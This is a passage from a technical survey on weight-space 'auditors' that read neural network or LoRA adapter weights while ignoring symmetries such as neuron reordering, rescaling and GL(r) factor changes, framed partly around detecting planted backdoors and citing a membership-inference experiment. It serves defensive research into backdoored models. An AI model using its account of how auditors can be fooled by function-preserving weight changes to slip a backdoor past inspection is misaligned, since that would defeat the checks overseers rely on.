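| CelebA: CLIP score (error, lower is better) | 0.988 | 0.175 | 0.148 | 0.169 | **0.111** |
| CelebA: five attributes of the celebrity (accuracy) | 72.4% | 87.2% | 77.3% | 89.1% | **91.3%** |
| Imagenette: which classes were used (accuracy) | 49.6% | 87.8% | 65.6% | 88.9% | **90.4%** |
| Imagenette: how many classes were used (accuracy) | 20.9% | 35.2% | **73.1%** | 31.6% | 46.8% |
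| Qwen2: which sources were used (accuracy) | 51.6% | 55.0% | 55.1% | **62.5%** | 60.5% |
| Qwen2: validation loss (R²) | 0.113 | 0.821 | **0.999** | 0.987 | 0.998 |
| Qwen2: accuracy on a science test (R²) | 0.107 | 0.965 | 0.983 | 0.981 | **0.987** |

The plain reader failed in two ways. On CLIP scores its training error was only 0.047, so it had largely memorised the training adapters. On the celebrities' attributes it couldn't fit even the training data well.

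The aligned reader is sensitive to rescaling, but it came close to the full-product reader on several tasks. This is only limited evidence that the sensitivity is harmless, because all the adapters in each collection came from similar training procedures and nobody had rescaled them.

Singular values predicted general performance well but did much worse at identifying what an adapter had learned. On Imagenette, their predictions were correct for 65.6% of the classes, compared with 90.4% for GL-net. A backdoor is a specific piece of learned behaviour, so the tasks that test what an adapter has learned are probably the better guide for an auditor. None of these experiments tested backdoor detection directly.

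GL-net did much worse than the singular-value reader on only one task, counting the Imagenette classes, where its accuracy was 46.8% against 73.1%. Putterman and colleagues suspected that GL-net was recognising each class separately and adding up the answers. With 90.4% accuracy per class, all ten answers are right about 36% of the time, and the errors cancel out in another 10% of cases, which gives an expected accuracy of about 46%. When they trained GL-net to recognise classes and added up its answers themselves, the accuracy was 43.5%. The same strategy would give the singular-value reader only 21%, so its higher accuracy must come from something else. The number of training pictures apparently affects the size of an update in a way that singular values capture directly. GL-net could in principle represent this pattern but didn't learn it.

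The results on the sources of the Qwen2 training data are weaker than they appear. The researchers chose the number of omitted sources uniformly from 1 to 19 and then omitted that many of the 19 at random. Someone who knew only how many were omitted could give the same answer for every source and be right about 75% of the time, while the best reader reached 62.5%.

Speed was a clearer success. The researchers timed the readers on adapters for models of up to 175 billion parameters, assuming rank 4 and one adapted matrix per layer. GL-net took seconds at most per adapter, while the full-product reader ran out of memory on the largest models. A later version of the work, *GL Equivariant Metanetworks for Learning on Low Rank Weight Spaces* (Putterman, Lim and colleagues, 2025), reports that the readers can estimate CLIP scores and science-test accuracy more than 50,000 times faster than standard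 evaluation. It also reports that readers trained on adapters for one base model can work on adapters for others in the same family.

That transfer is useful because Φ and Ψ are specific to certain matrices in one base model. Every LoRA adapter has the same GL(r) symmetry, so the theory behind GL-net still applies to a new base, but a base with different dimensions needs new Φ and Ψ matrices.

### Reading outputs on learned inputs

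Another kind of auditor avoids the list of symmetries altogether. It runs the model f on a fixed set of inputs, called probes, and passes the outputs to a classifier C:

verdict = C(f(p₁), f(p₂), …, f(pₖ)).

A function-preserving change leaves every f(pᵢ) the same, so the verdict can't change, apart from rounding. This holds even for symmetries that nobody has listed and for changes that can't be undone. The developer also doesn't have to redesign the auditor for a new architecture, as long as the models accept the same inputs and produce the same kind of output.

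Training adjusts the probes as well as the classifier. In *Deep Linear Probe Generators for Weight Space Learning* (2024), Kahana, Horwitz and colleagues found that adjusting each probe separately worked poorly. On networks that each encode one picture of a piece of clothing, a classifier using 128 probes learned this way identified the type of clothing with 80.8% accuracy, compared with 85.6% using 128 random probes. Their method, ProbeGen, produces all the probes from one shared generator, a stack of linear layers with no nonlinear functions between them. This limits overfitting and raised the accuracy to 87.7%. A graph-based reader of the weights reached 72.7% without probes and 74.5% with them. ProbeGen also did better than the graph-based reader at ranking small image classifiers by accuracy, and used 30 to 1,000 times fewer operations than other leading methods.

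The saving depends on the audited networks being tiny, and for adapters the comparison reverses. Suppose a rank-16 adapter covers 224 matrices, each 4,096 × 4,096. Reducing all its factors to an outer dimension of 32 takes GL-net about 2 billion operations. A base model with 8 billion parameters needs about 16 billion operations per token, so a single 100-token probe takes roughly 800 times as many as this reduction.

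Kahana and colleagues compare probing to analysing a program by running it. Probing shares the drawbacks of other behavioural tests, since the auditor has to run an untrusted model and can't detect a backdoor that doesn't affect the model's outputs on the probes.

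## Reducing weights to a canonical form

Reducing weights to a canonical form handles the symmetry in a preprocessing step, so the auditor can be any ordinary classifier. *Equivariant Frames and the Impossibility of Continuous Canonicalization* (Dym, Lawrence and Siegel, 2024) defines a canonical form by two conditions on the map y that computes it from a weight file w. First, y(gw) = y(w) for every g in the symmetry group. Second, y(w) lies in the orbit of w. The first condition makes the verdict C(y(w)) invariant for any classifier C. The second ensures that y(w) is a model that computes the same function as w, so the classifier loses no information about that function.

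### Normalising and sorting neurons

In a ReLU network with one hidden layer, let aⱼ be the list of neuron j's incoming weights and bias, rⱼ the length of that list, and vⱼ the outgoing weight. Cha and colleagues replace

(aⱼ, vⱼ) with (aⱼ/rⱼ, rⱼvⱼ).

Rescaling a neuron by c multiplies rⱼ by c, so the division cancels c. The method then sorts the neurons in dictionary order, by the first number, then by the second if the first numbers are equal, and so on.

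The two-neuron network from the first section has the file (3, 1, 2), (1, −2, −5). The input weight vectors have lengths √10 and √5, so the normalised neurons are (0.95, 0.32, 6.32) and (0.45, −0.89, −11.18), and sorting puts the second one first. One equivalent file is (2, −4, −2.5), (6, 2, 1). Its lengths are √20 and √40, and normalising and sorting it gives the same six numbers in the same order.

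A neuron whose incoming weights and bias are all zero can't be normalised, because that would mean dividing by zero. It contributes nothing to the output, so Cha and colleagues also set its outgoing weight to zero. If two neurons have the same normalised incoming weights and bias, the developer sorts them by outgoing weight. In a deeper network, the developer has to work layer by layer from the input, because sorting one layer rearranges the incoming weights of the next.

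The method removes only the effects of reordering and rescaling neurons, so splitting a neuron into copies, as in the previous section, still changes the canonical form. Canonical weights can also be hard to learn from. On the shape networks described earlier, a simple model trained on the flattened canonical weights was right 71.7% of the time, compared with 97.5% for one trained on statistics of the normalised weights.

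Part of the difficulty may be that sorting is fragile, a drawback that *Functional Similarity Metric for Neural Networks* (2026) points out. Suppose two normalised neurons begin (0.600, 0.800) and (0.601, −0.799). If training had produced 0.599 instead of 0.601, the neurons would have swapped places, and the second number in the file would be about −0.8 instead of 0.8, although the network had barely changed.

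### Aligning a network to a reference

An alternative to sorting is to choose one reference model and reorder the neurons of every other model to match it as closely as possible. Reordering doesn't change the function a network computes. For a single layer, the Hungarian algorithm finds the one-to-one matching with the smallest total distance. In a deep network, however, the best ordering of one layer depends on the ordering of its neighbors, and finding the best orderings for all layers together is NP-hard, meaning that no known method is fast in every case. *DeepWeightFlow* (2026) therefore uses Git Re-Basin, a greedy method that improves the ordering of one layer at a time.

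A greedy search can stop at different orderings depending on where it starts. Two files from the same orbit may therefore end up different, so the result only approximates a canonical form. The method also assumes that the models have equivalent architectures, as *Permutation-Equivariant Flow Matching for Alignment-Free Neural Weight Generation* (2026) notes. Most methods align one model to another, as the survey *Model Merging* (2026) explains, so the result also depends on which reference model the developer chose.

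A privacy experiment by Cretu and colleagues shows how much alignment can matter. In a membership-inference attack, the attacker tries to learn whether a particular record was in a model's training data. The attacker trains similar models, called shadow models, on known data and uses them to train a classifier that recognises signs of membership. Their classifier read the activations of the second-to-last layer rather than the weights, but it depended on neuron order in the same way.

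| Source of the classifier's training examples | AUROC on the target model |
|---|---|
| The target model itself | 0.805 |
| Shadow models with the target's initial weights | 0.750 |
| Shadow models with other initial weights | 0.509 |
| The same shadow models, aligned to the target | 0.813 |

Without alignment, the classifier did no better than guessing, although the activations contained plenty of evidence. Alignment recovered all of that evidence. The small gain over the first row may come from the extra training examples that the ten shadow models provided.

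The researchers also tried a simple canonical form that sorts neurons by the sum of their incoming weights. It was the only technique that did not improve this attack. They suggest the sum is too coarse a description of a neuron. Matching also had limited effect in the widest layer, with 500 neurons, where the best method reduced the distance between the weights of the shadow and target models only from 30.98 to 29.35. The researchers attribute this partly to matching errors that spread from neighbouring layers.

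For models fine-tuned from a public base, the base is the natural reference. Unlike sorting, aligning a model to the base should preserve the neuron order these models share and undo only later changes to that order.

### The canonical form of an adapter

For LoRA, the singular value decomposition (SVD) of the update gives a canonical description:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … + σᵣuᵣvᵣᵀ.

Each component has a singular value σₖ, an input direction vₖ and an output direction uₖ. The components depend only on ΔW, so all factor pairs (BG, G⁻¹A) give the same ones, apart from the ambiguities discussed below. If the classifier takes a pair of factors as input, it can use UΣ^½ and Σ^½Vᵀ, which are a balanced pair in the original orbit if ΔW has rank r.

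Han and colleagues compute the components without writing out ΔW, in three steps:

1. Factor B as Q_B R_B and Aᵀ as Q_A R_A. This is a thin QR decomposition, in which the columns of each Q have length 1 and are perpendicular, and each R is a small r-by-r matrix with zeros below the diagonal.
2. Multiply the small matrices to get the core M = R_B R_Aᵀ, and compute its SVD, M = ÛΣV̂ᵀ.
3. Set U = Q_BÛ and V = Q_AV̂.

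These steps give an exact SVD, because BA = Q_B M Q_Aᵀ and the Q matrices preserve lengths and angles.

Take the earlier example, B = diag(1, 2) and A = diag(3, 1). Both factors are already diagonal, so each Q is the identity and M = diag(3, 2). The components are

- σ₁ = 3, with u₁ = v₁ = (1, 0)
- σ₂ = 2, with u₂ = v₂ = (0, 1).

The transformed pair was BG = [1 1; 0 2] and G⁻¹A = [3 −1; 0 1]. The first factor already has a zero below the diagonal, so Q_B is again the identity. The QR decomposition of the second factor's transpose gives

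Q_A = (1/√10)[3 1; −1 3], R_A = (1/√10)[10 −1; 0 3].

The core is now

M = (1/√10)[9 3; −2 6].

The entries of M differ from those of diag(3, 2), but its singular values are still 3 and 2 because MMᵀ = diag(9, 4). The output directions of M are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and its input directions are (3, 1)/√10 and (−1, 3)/√10. Multiplying the input directions by Q_A turns them into (1, 0) and (0, 1), so the final components are the same as before.

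The amount of computation grows with (d_out + d_in)r² + r³ instead of d_out·d_in·r, where d_out and d_in are the dimensions of ΔW. For a 4,096 × 4,096 update of rank 16, the first expression is about 128 times smaller. In Han and colleagues' timings, this method took a median of 0.779 milliseconds and a direct SVD took 73.17, a speed-up of about 93 times. In 32-bit arithmetic, the two methods' singular values differed by a median of about 3 parts in a million.

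### W2T, a Transformer that reads the components

Han and colleagues' auditor, W2T, treats each component as a token. Separate trained layers compress uₖ and vₖ, another layer combines them, and a function of log(1 + σₖ) scales and shifts the result. One Transformer processes the tokens from each adapted matrix, and a weighted average then combines them, giving more weight to those with larger singular values. A second Transformer compares the matrices, using labels for each one's layer and type. W2T can therefore combine evidence from different matrices earlier than GL-net does.

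The researchers trained and tested W2T on four main collections of rank-8 adapters:

- **CelebA:** 10,177 adapters for Stable Diffusion, each trained on pictures of one celebrity. The task is to identify 40 attributes of that person.
- **CUB:** 11,788 adapters for the same image generator, each trained on one picture of a bird, with 312 attributes to identify.
- **GoEmotions:** 20,000 adapters for the language model Llama-3.2-3B, each trained on one short text. The task is to identify which of 28 emotions the text expresses.
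- **ARC-Easy:** 10,000 adapters for the same language model, trained on science questions with varied settings. The task is to predict each adapter's test accuracy.

They compared it with GL-net and three readers of the raw factors. The last column of the table gives a ranking score out of 100 from a search test, in which readers trained on ARC-Easy had to find adapters for the same task as a query adapter.

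| Reader | CelebA (AUROC) | CUB (AUROC) | GoEmotions (AUROC) | ARC-Easy (mean error, points) | Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 0.516 | 0.478 | 0.494 | 1.29 | 27.8 |
| Convolutional network | 0.607 | 0.502 | 0.518 | 0.89 | 24.5 |
| Vision Transformer | 0.491 | 0.504 | 0.498 | 0.77 | 25.3 |
| GL-net | 0.895 | 0.698 | 0.478 | 0.43 | 44.0 |
| W2T | **0.896** | **0.737** | **0.613** | **0.32** | **65.7** |

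On the image adapters, most of the improvement came from handling the symmetry at all, and the two methods that do so were almost equal on CelebA. W2T had larger leads elsewhere, but the two auditors also differ in architecture, so those leads don't prove that a canonical form is better than built-in invariance. Han and colleagues suggest that the Transformer's greater capacity explains why W2T improved faster with more training data. W2T had the best result on emotions, but it was still weak. The search results also varied. On adapters for mathematics problems, comparing the raw factors scored 33.4, while W2T scored 25.0.

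Removing either of W2T's Transformer stages lowered its CelebA scores slightly. Replacing the components with flattened raw factors lowered the scores almost to those of the raw-factor readers, but it also removed the division into separate components, so symmetry may not account for the whole drop.

The test with random G matrices, described earlier, is more direct because it changes only the factors. W2T's predictions and its internal summary of each adapter hardly changed, even under the strongest transformations. The mathematics guarantees this result, so the test mainly shows that rounding had little effect for these adapters.

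### Free signs and nearly equal singular values

The SVD isn't quite unique. Each pair uₖ and vₖ can change sign together, so a rank-16 update has 2¹⁶ = 65,536 equally valid sets of signs. According to its documentation, PyTorch's *torch.linalg.svd*, a standard SVD routine, may return different singular vectors on different hardware and software. An auditor could therefore receive different inputs from the same file on two machines.

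A sign convention removes the sign ambiguity in uₖ and vₖ. One such convention makes the entry of uₖ with the largest absolute value positive and flips vₖ to match. But this can turn nearly identical vectors into nearly opposite ones. For example, it leaves (0.71, −0.70) unchanged but changes (0.70, −0.71) to (−0.70, 0.71).

Equal singular values cause more ambiguity. If σ₁ = σ₂, any rotation of u₁ and u₂ gives the same update, as long as v₁ and v₂ rotate in the same way. The directions are then arbitrary. When the singular values are almost equal, the directions exist but can change abruptly. Compare

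[1+ε 0; 0 1] and [1 ε; ε 1].

For ε = 0.001, corresponding entries of the two matrices differ by at most 0.001. The first matrix has the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), while the second has (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2. The two sets of directions differ by 45 degrees, however small ε is.

Yu, Wang and Samworth (2014), in *A useful variant of the Davis–Kahan theorem for statisticians*, give a bound that explains when this can happen. For a symmetric matrix, a change E turns a principal direction by an angle θ with

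sin θ ≤ 2‖E‖/gap,

where ‖E‖ is the largest singular value of E and the gap is the distance to the nearest other eigenvalue. In the example, ‖E‖ is about 0.0016 and the gap is 0.001, so the bound is 3.2. Since a sine never exceeds 1, the bound guarantees nothing. If the same change is made to diag(3, 2), where the gap is 1, the directions turn by at most 0.2 degrees. Yu and colleagues prove a similar bound for matrices that aren't symmetric or square.

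In practice, near-ties between singular values can break the invariance. Rounding the stored BG and G⁻¹A changes their product slightly, and if two singular values are close, that may be enough to rotate the corresponding singular vectors. Training rarely produces exact ties, but with 16 singular values in each of several hundred matrices, some will be close together.

Padding causes a related problem. A component with σₖ = 0 contributes nothing to the update, but the SVD still returns directions for it, and these can depend on the arbitrary numbers in the padded rows. W2T's weighted average gives such a component no weight, but the first Transformer may already have mixed its token with the others. Setting the directions to zero whenever the singular value is negligible would prevent this.

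### Why no convention removes every jump

Dym and colleagues prove that for many symmetries, every canonical form must jump somewhere. Their main results concern n vectors with d numbers each:

- For reorderings of the vectors, no continuous canonical form exists if n and d are both greater than 1.
- For rotations and reflections of all the vectors together, none exists if n > d.
- For rotations alone, none exists if n ≥ d ≥ 2.

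Single numbers are an exception to the first result, because sorting them is continuous. If 1.000 and 1.001 swap places, each position in the sorted list changes by only 0.001. But a neuron has at least two weights, one incoming and one outgoing, so any method of sorting neurons must have jumps.

The second result covers signs when d = 1, since the only reflection of a single number is a change of sign. The update uuᵀ, with u = (cos t, sin t), shows why no sign convention can be continuous. As t goes from 0 to 180 degrees, the update changes smoothly and returns to its starting value. If u also changed smoothly, it would go from (1, 0) to (−1, 0), and the same update would have two canonical forms. Any valid convention therefore has to flip the sign abruptly at some value of t.

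A canonical form can be useful even if it has jumps. Dym and colleagues turned images of handwritten digits into sets of 100 points in random order and trained an ordinary network to recognise them. It reached 25.5% accuracy without a canonical form and 85.6% when they sorted the points from left to right. A method without jumps, described below, reached 88.7%, so sorting gave most of the benefit.

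The theorem also applies only to canonical forms that belong to the original orbit, which for an adapter means pairs of factors. The product ΔW is a single matrix, so the theorem does not cover it. ΔW changes smoothly with the factors and, when they have full rank, uniquely determines their orbit. An auditor that reads ΔW, or a compressed version of it as GL-net does, therefore avoids the jumps.

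### Ways to avoid the jumps

**Weighted frames.** Dym and colleagues' method averages the classifier's output over several canonical forms. It projects the neurons onto several fixed directions and sorts them along each one. Each ordering's weight in the average is proportional to the smallest gap between any two projected neurons. This weight falls to zero as two neurons get close to swapping places, so the average doesn't jump when they swap.

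When all the neurons are different, n(d − 1) directions are enough. For 32 neurons with 3 numbers each, that means 64 orderings. A SwiGLU block in Llama-2-7B, with 11,008 channels of 12,288 numbers each, would need about 135 million orderings. Sampling random directions takes less computation but is noisier. In the digit experiment, a sampled version scored 74.2% with one ordering per test example and 88.7% with 25. *A Canonicalization Perspective on Invariant and Equivariant Learning* (2024) similarly recommends using a set of forms for inputs that have no single canonical form.

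**Sign-invariant features.** Lim, Robinson and colleagues (2022), in *Sign and Basis Invariant Networks for Spectral Graph Representation Learning*, process a direction v with a trained network φ and use φ(v) + φ(−v). Flipping v only swaps the two terms. They prove that every continuous function that ignores the sign of v has this form. For an adapter, the corresponding formula is

φ(uₖ, vₖ) + φ(−uₖ, −vₖ),

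which ignores joint sign flips but can still distinguish ΔW from −ΔW.

**Subspace projectors.** Lim and colleagues put the eigenvectors that share an eigenvalue into the columns of a matrix V and use VVᵀ, which stays the same when V is replaced by VR for any rotation R. An adapter's input and output directions rotate together, so the matching quantity is UVᵀ, computed from the components that share a singular value. Using UUᵀ and VVᵀ instead would lose the information about how input directions pair with output directions.

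But the auditor would then have to decide which singular values count as equal, and values near the threshold would cause a new jump. Huang, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Stability of Expressive Positional Encodings for Graphs*, call this a "hard partition" and replace it with a smooth weighting. For adapters, their formula becomes

U diag(f(σ₁), …, f(σᵣ)) Vᵀ,

where f is a continuous function with f(0) = 0. Choosing f(σ) = σ gives ΔW itself, while other choices emphasise large or small components. For the two matrices above, the formula gives

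[f(1+ε) 0; 0 f(1)] and ½[p+q p−q; p−q p+q], with p = f(1+ε) and q = f(1−ε).

Both approach f(1) times the identity matrix as ε shrinks, so the 45-degree jump disappears. The condition f(0) = 0 also removes the arbitrary directions that padding creates. The result is as large as ΔW, but a developer could compress it from both sides, as GL-net does. The auditor should include every nonzero component, because keeping only the largest few would bring back the jump when the values on either side of the cutoff are close.

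### Using a canonical form in practice

The classifier needs canonical inputs during both training and testing. Cha and colleagues warn that applying the canonical form only at test time creates a distribution shift, because the classifier was trained on inputs that were not in that form.

The developer should also give the auditor a record of every convention, including the sorting rule, the sign rule, the reference model and the version of the numerical software. On a GPU, PyTorch's SVD routine by default tries one algorithm and switches to another if the first fails, so it may process two files with different algorithms. Choosing one algorithm explicitly avoids this. For adapters, the singular values must also include the scale s.

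Finally, the auditor should check that the canonical file still represents the original model. For an adapter, it can multiply a few random vectors by both sUΣVᵀ and sBA and compare the results, without forming either matrix. For a full network, it can run both versions on the same inputs. Large discrepancies are most likely when G is nearly singular, because the factors then contain huge numbers that cancel in the product. If entries of 100 million cancel, 32-bit rounding errors can be several units, which is larger than the whole update in the example above. Using 64-bit arithmetic reduces these errors. If the discrepancy remains, the auditor should flag the file instead of giving a verdict.

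## Training on transformed copies of the weights

Augmentation requires only a way to sample from the symmetry, whereas built-in invariance and canonical forms require the developer to work out an exact method for each symmetry. Each time the training procedure loads a weight file w with label y, it draws a random member g of the symmetry, computes the transformed file gw, and trains the auditor to predict y from gw. For a LoRA adapter, g is a random invertible matrix G.

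With this method, the auditor can have any architecture. Kahana and colleagues note that earlier auditors with standard architectures used augmentation to encourage them to ignore neuron order. The method is most attractive for full language models, because no single auditor design covers all their symmetries. To make a copy, a developer can fold in the normalisation gains, rotate the residual stream, reorder the SwiGLU channels and apply a random invertible matrix inside each head, one after another. Reordering only moves numbers, but rotating a residual stream of 4,096 coordinates takes about 4,096 multiplications per weight, as much computation as running the model on 4,000 tokens.

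Augmentation lowers the auditor's average error on the copies drawn in training, but it doesn't limit the error on the worst copy or on copies of a file the auditor has never seen. Cha and colleagues trained a reader that applies the same small network to every neuron and averages the results, so it ignored neuron order by design but not neuron scale. When they reordered and rescaled the test networks, its accuracy at naming shapes fell from 96.7% to 20.0% without augmentation, and from 100% to 95.0% with it. On networks that encode handwritten digits, 38% of the augmented reader's predictions still changed.

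### Finite symmetries

A layer has a finite number of neuron orderings, so a developer can sample them with equal probability. But a 32-neuron layer has 2.6 × 10³⁵ orderings, and a training run with a million steps covers almost none of them. The auditor therefore has to learn from a tiny sample that order never matters.

In *Improved Generalization of Weight Space Networks via Augmentations*, Shamsian, Navon and colleagues (2024) tested whether an ordinary transformer can learn to ignore neuron order by training on randomly reordered copies of the weights. Each input was the weights of a small network, with hidden layers of 32 neurons, that encodes one picture of a piece of clothing. The task was to name the type of clothing. The transformer was right 27.6% of the time without augmentation and 28.9% with random reordering. DWSNets, which ignore neuron order by design, reached 68.3%. The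 two architectures differ in other ways too, but random reordering did little to close the gap.

Some symmetries produce few enough transformed copies to train on all of them. The components of a rank-4 adapter can be ordered and signed in only 4! × 2⁴ = 384 ways, but at rank 16 there are more than 10¹⁸ ways.

### Symmetries with no uniform distribution

Rescaling has no uniform distribution to sample from. Under a uniform distribution over positive scale factors, doubling every factor would change nothing, so the ranges 1 to 2, 2 to 4, 4 to 8 and so on would all have the same probability. There are infinitely many such ranges, so their probabilities can't add up to 1. GL(r) includes rescaling, so it has no uniform distribution either. In both cases, the developer has to choose a range to sample from.

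Cha and colleagues drew their scale factors from the powers of two between 1/16 and 16. For the neuron (3, 1, 2) from the first example, this gives incoming weights between about 0.19 and 48. Scaling the neuron by 1,000 gives (3,000, 1,000, 0.002), which computes the same function, but its incoming weight is more than 60 times the largest value that training could have produced from this neuron. If the auditor is itself a ReLU network, its score eventually rises or falls in a straight line as its inputs grow, and no training example has tested which way it goes at that scale. A wider range of scale factors still has limits, and the auditor then has to learn from files whose weights vary much more.

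Sine neurons have the same problem, because their biases have infinitely many equivalent values. Cha and colleagues trained a reader of hidden-neuron responses on copies whose biases they had shifted by one period in either direction. At test time, a one-period shift changed 18.0% of its predictions, compared with 61.6% for the same reader trained without the shifted copies. A three-period shift, which was outside the training range, changed 43.5%. Accuracy changed much less, from 29.4% on the original files to 27.8% after the three-period shift.

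A developer can often avoid the problem by removing the unbounded part of a symmetry exactly and sampling only the rest. For a ReLU network, the developer normalises the neurons' scales and then reorders the neurons at random. For an adapter, balancing the factors leaves only the rotations and reflections in GL(r), which have a uniform distribution. To sample one, the developer can fill an r-by-r matrix with independent normal random numbers, compute its QR decomposition with a positive diagonal in R, and keep Q. For most adapter auditors, however, reading ΔW is simpler and requires no sampling.

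Augmentation can also help after an exact method has dealt with the symmetry. Cha and colleagues repeated the shape experiment with four sets of random seeds and gave their reader canonical inputs. The reader scored 95.6% without augmentation and 99.0% with it, and its verdicts never changed in either case.

### Gains that don't come from symmetry

Shamsian and colleagues report that augmentation can help as much as having up to ten times more training data. That result comes mainly from MixUp, which blends the weights of two networks and their labels in the same proportions. The blended network computes a new function, so MixUp isn't a symmetry augmentation. The best version first reorders one network's neurons to match the other's.

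The table gives the accuracy of a DWSNet on three collections of sine networks, which encode 3D shapes, clothing and small photographs. The training set has one network per object in every row except the last.

| Training method | Preserves the function? | 3D shapes | Clothing | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | – | 16.2% | 68.3% | 39.4% |
| Random sign flips | Yes | 20.1% | 71.4% | 31.0% |
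| Random bias shifts | Yes | 4.7% | 58.2% | 24.3% |
| Random noise | No | 14.1% | 68.5% | 38.4% |
| MixUp after alignment | No | 27.4% | 75.7% | 42.8% |
| No augmentation, 5 or 10 networks per object | – | 30.3% | 76.0% | 40.6% |

On clothing, MixUp nearly matched training on ten networks per object. Of the two exact symmetries, sign flips raised accuracy on two collections and lowered it on the third, while bias shifts lowered it on all three, although they never made a label wrong. A plausible reason is that ordinary training leaves biases in a narrow range, so the shifts added training files unlike any in the test set. The study measured accuracy only on ordinary files, so it doesn't show how much steadier the verdicts became on transformed ones. A developer who uses augmentation for that steadiness may lose some accuracy on ordinary files.

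### How much data a built-in symmetry saves

Theory for some simple models predicts that building in a symmetry with N members reduces the number of training examples needed by a factor of about N. Adly (2026), in *Measuring the Symmetry-Data Exchange Rate*, tested this on a toy problem with an exactly known symmetry. The inputs are points in a ring, and the two labels alternate around it so that rotating a point by 1/N of a full turn never changes its label. All the models use the same 1,185-parameter network. The invariant model runs this network on all N rotated copies of a point and averages the outputs. Adly recorded the smallest training set with which at least three of five runs reached 80% accuracy, then repeated the experiment with new random seeds and a faster training procedure.

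| N | Invariant, first run | Unconstrained, first run | Invariant, repeat | Unconstrained, repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| 4 | 50 | 200 | 50 | 200 |
| 6 | 100 | 800 | 100 | 800 |
| 8 | 200 | 1,600 | 800 | 1,600 |
| 12 | 400 | 6,400 | 1,600 | 3,200 |

At N = 12, the saving was a factor of 16 in the first run but only 2 in the repeat. Adly summarises the results as an exchange rate, which is 1 if doubling N doubles the saving. The first run gave 1.28 and the repeat 0.47, and a more cautious uncertainty interval runs from −0.63 to 1.72. A further test with more closely spaced training sizes was inconclusive. The experiment suggests that a built-in symmetry saves data but doesn't establish how much. The rule also can't extend literally to neuron order, because an unconstrained auditor would then need 10³⁵ times as many files.

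Adly also built a wrong symmetry into a model, using the same number of copies but rotating them by 0.7 times the correct angle. At N = 8, this model needed 6,400 examples, four times as many as the unconstrained one, and at N = 12 it never reached the target. An augmentation that isn't a symmetry, such as rescaling the gate in a SwiGLU block, could do similar damage, because it teaches the auditor to ignore differences that matter. The developer should therefore run a sample of the transformed models to check that their outputs are unchanged before using them for training.

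In this study's augmentation experiment, Adly's training procedure averaged the model's scores over all N copies before computing the error, so no single copy had to produce the right answer. Scores of 9, −1 and −1 have a positive average, so they would count as correct for a positive example, although two of the three are wrong. In the first run, a model trained this way but given only one copy at test time never reached the target when N was 3 or more. This result doesn't show how well ordinary augmentation would work, because ordinary augmentation computes the error for each copy separately.

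When Adly also averaged over the copies at test time, the augmented model performed the same computation as the invariant one, and their accuracy was identical after every pass through the data in all 245 pairs of runs. Adly notes that this equivalence holds only when the invariant model averages its final output. An auditor with equivariant layers, such as a graph network over neurons, is not equivalent to an ordinary network whose outputs are averaged over the copies.

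### Averaging verdicts over transformed copies

Test-time averaging can turn any auditor C into an invariant one if the symmetry is finite. For a symmetry with members g₁ to g_N, the averaged score is

V(w) = [C(g₁w) + C(g₂w) + … + C(g_Nw)]/N.

Replacing w with an equivalent file hw only reorders the N copies, so V doesn't change. An auditor of rank-4 adapters could average over all 384 combinations of reorderings and sign flips in this way, but it still wouldn't be invariant to the rest of GL(4).

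For larger symmetries, the developer has to average over a random sample. Suppose an auditor's score varies from copy to copy with a standard deviation of 0.2. The average over 100 uniformly chosen copies has a standard error of 0.02, so two equivalent files will typically get scores about 0.03 apart. Their verdicts can still differ if the scores are close to the threshold. Halving the standard error takes four times as many copies.

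When a symmetry is unbounded, even a complete average over the chosen range isn't invariant. Suppose the auditor averages over nine scaled versions of a neuron, one for each power of two from 1/16 to 16. If the neuron's scale is doubled beforehand, eight of the nine versions are the same as the original's, but if it is multiplied by 1,000, none are.

Averaging can also make an auditor much worse. Cha and colleagues took several readers that had been trained without augmentation and averaged their predictions over 16 versions of each file. Guessing would be right about 10% of the time.

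| Networks encode | Reader's input | One file | Average over 16 versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Weight statistics | 31.6% | 12.9% |
| Photographs | Weight statistics | 17.8% | 10.6% |
| Photographs | Hidden values before the sine | 21.8% | 11.4% |
| Photographs | Hidden values after the sine | 16.8% | 18.4% |

For the usual training losses, averaging the auditor's predictions over the copies gives a loss no greater than the expected loss on one copy chosen at random. The loss can still be higher than on the original file if the auditor does better on originals than on other copies.

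Independently trained networks have their neurons in random order, so the original order is no easier for the auditor to interpret than any other, and averaging its predictions over reorderings should be safe. But training leaves weights at characteristic scales, which rescaling changes, and models fine-tuned from one base share a neuron order, which reordering changes. In those cases, averaging replaces a prediction on weights like those in the auditor's training data with many predictions on unfamiliar weights. The developer should average only over transformations that the auditor was also trained on.

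### Changes that only nearly preserve the function

Noise, rounding and light retraining usually change a model's outputs a little, and no useful auditor can be invariant to all such changes. Enough small steps lead from any weight file to any other, so an auditor whose verdict never changed after a small step would give every file the same verdict. The realistic aim is for verdicts to change rarely, and for this there is no exact alternative to augmentation.

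The evidence that training on transformed copies helps is encouraging but indirect. Adding random noise to the weights raised the accuracy of Shamsian and colleagues' graph-based reader from 68.8% to 77.6% on pictures of clothing and from 38.1% to 45.7% on photographs, but did little for the DWSNet. They also trained several networks for each picture from different starting weights, which varies the weights much more than light retraining would. Using more networks per picture improved accuracy even on pictures that were new to the reader. With the total fixed at 10,000 networks, ten for each of 1,000 pictures worked about as well as one for each of 10,000. This suggests that a backdoor auditor might benefit from training several networks with each backdoor, using different seeds, although nobody has shown that the result carries over from pictures to backdoors.

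An exact symmetry preserves a model's label, but rounding or retraining can remove a backdoor and make the label wrong. The developer planted the backdoors in the training set and knows their triggers, so they can test each altered model and relabel it if the backdoor no longer works.

For fine-tuned models, the developer should scale the noise to ΔW instead of the full weights. Shamsian and colleagues used noise about a third as large as the typical variation within each weight matrix. If a fine-tuned update is only a hundredth of the size of the base weights, that noise would be some 30 times larger than the update, and the auditor would learn little about the update.

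## Testing whether an auditor depends on arbitrary coordinates

A developer can find out whether a finished auditor depends on arbitrary coordinates without knowing how it works inside. The test needs only some weight files and a list of function-preserving changes. Cha and colleagues call it a function-preserving audit, and it runs roughly as follows:

1. Choose changes that preserve both the model's function and the label the auditor has to predict.
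2. Apply them to models that the auditor didn't see in training.
3. Run both versions of each model on the same inputs to confirm that the outputs match, apart from rounding.
4. Give both versions to the auditor and pair the two verdicts.
5. Report the accuracy on each version together with the disagreement rate.

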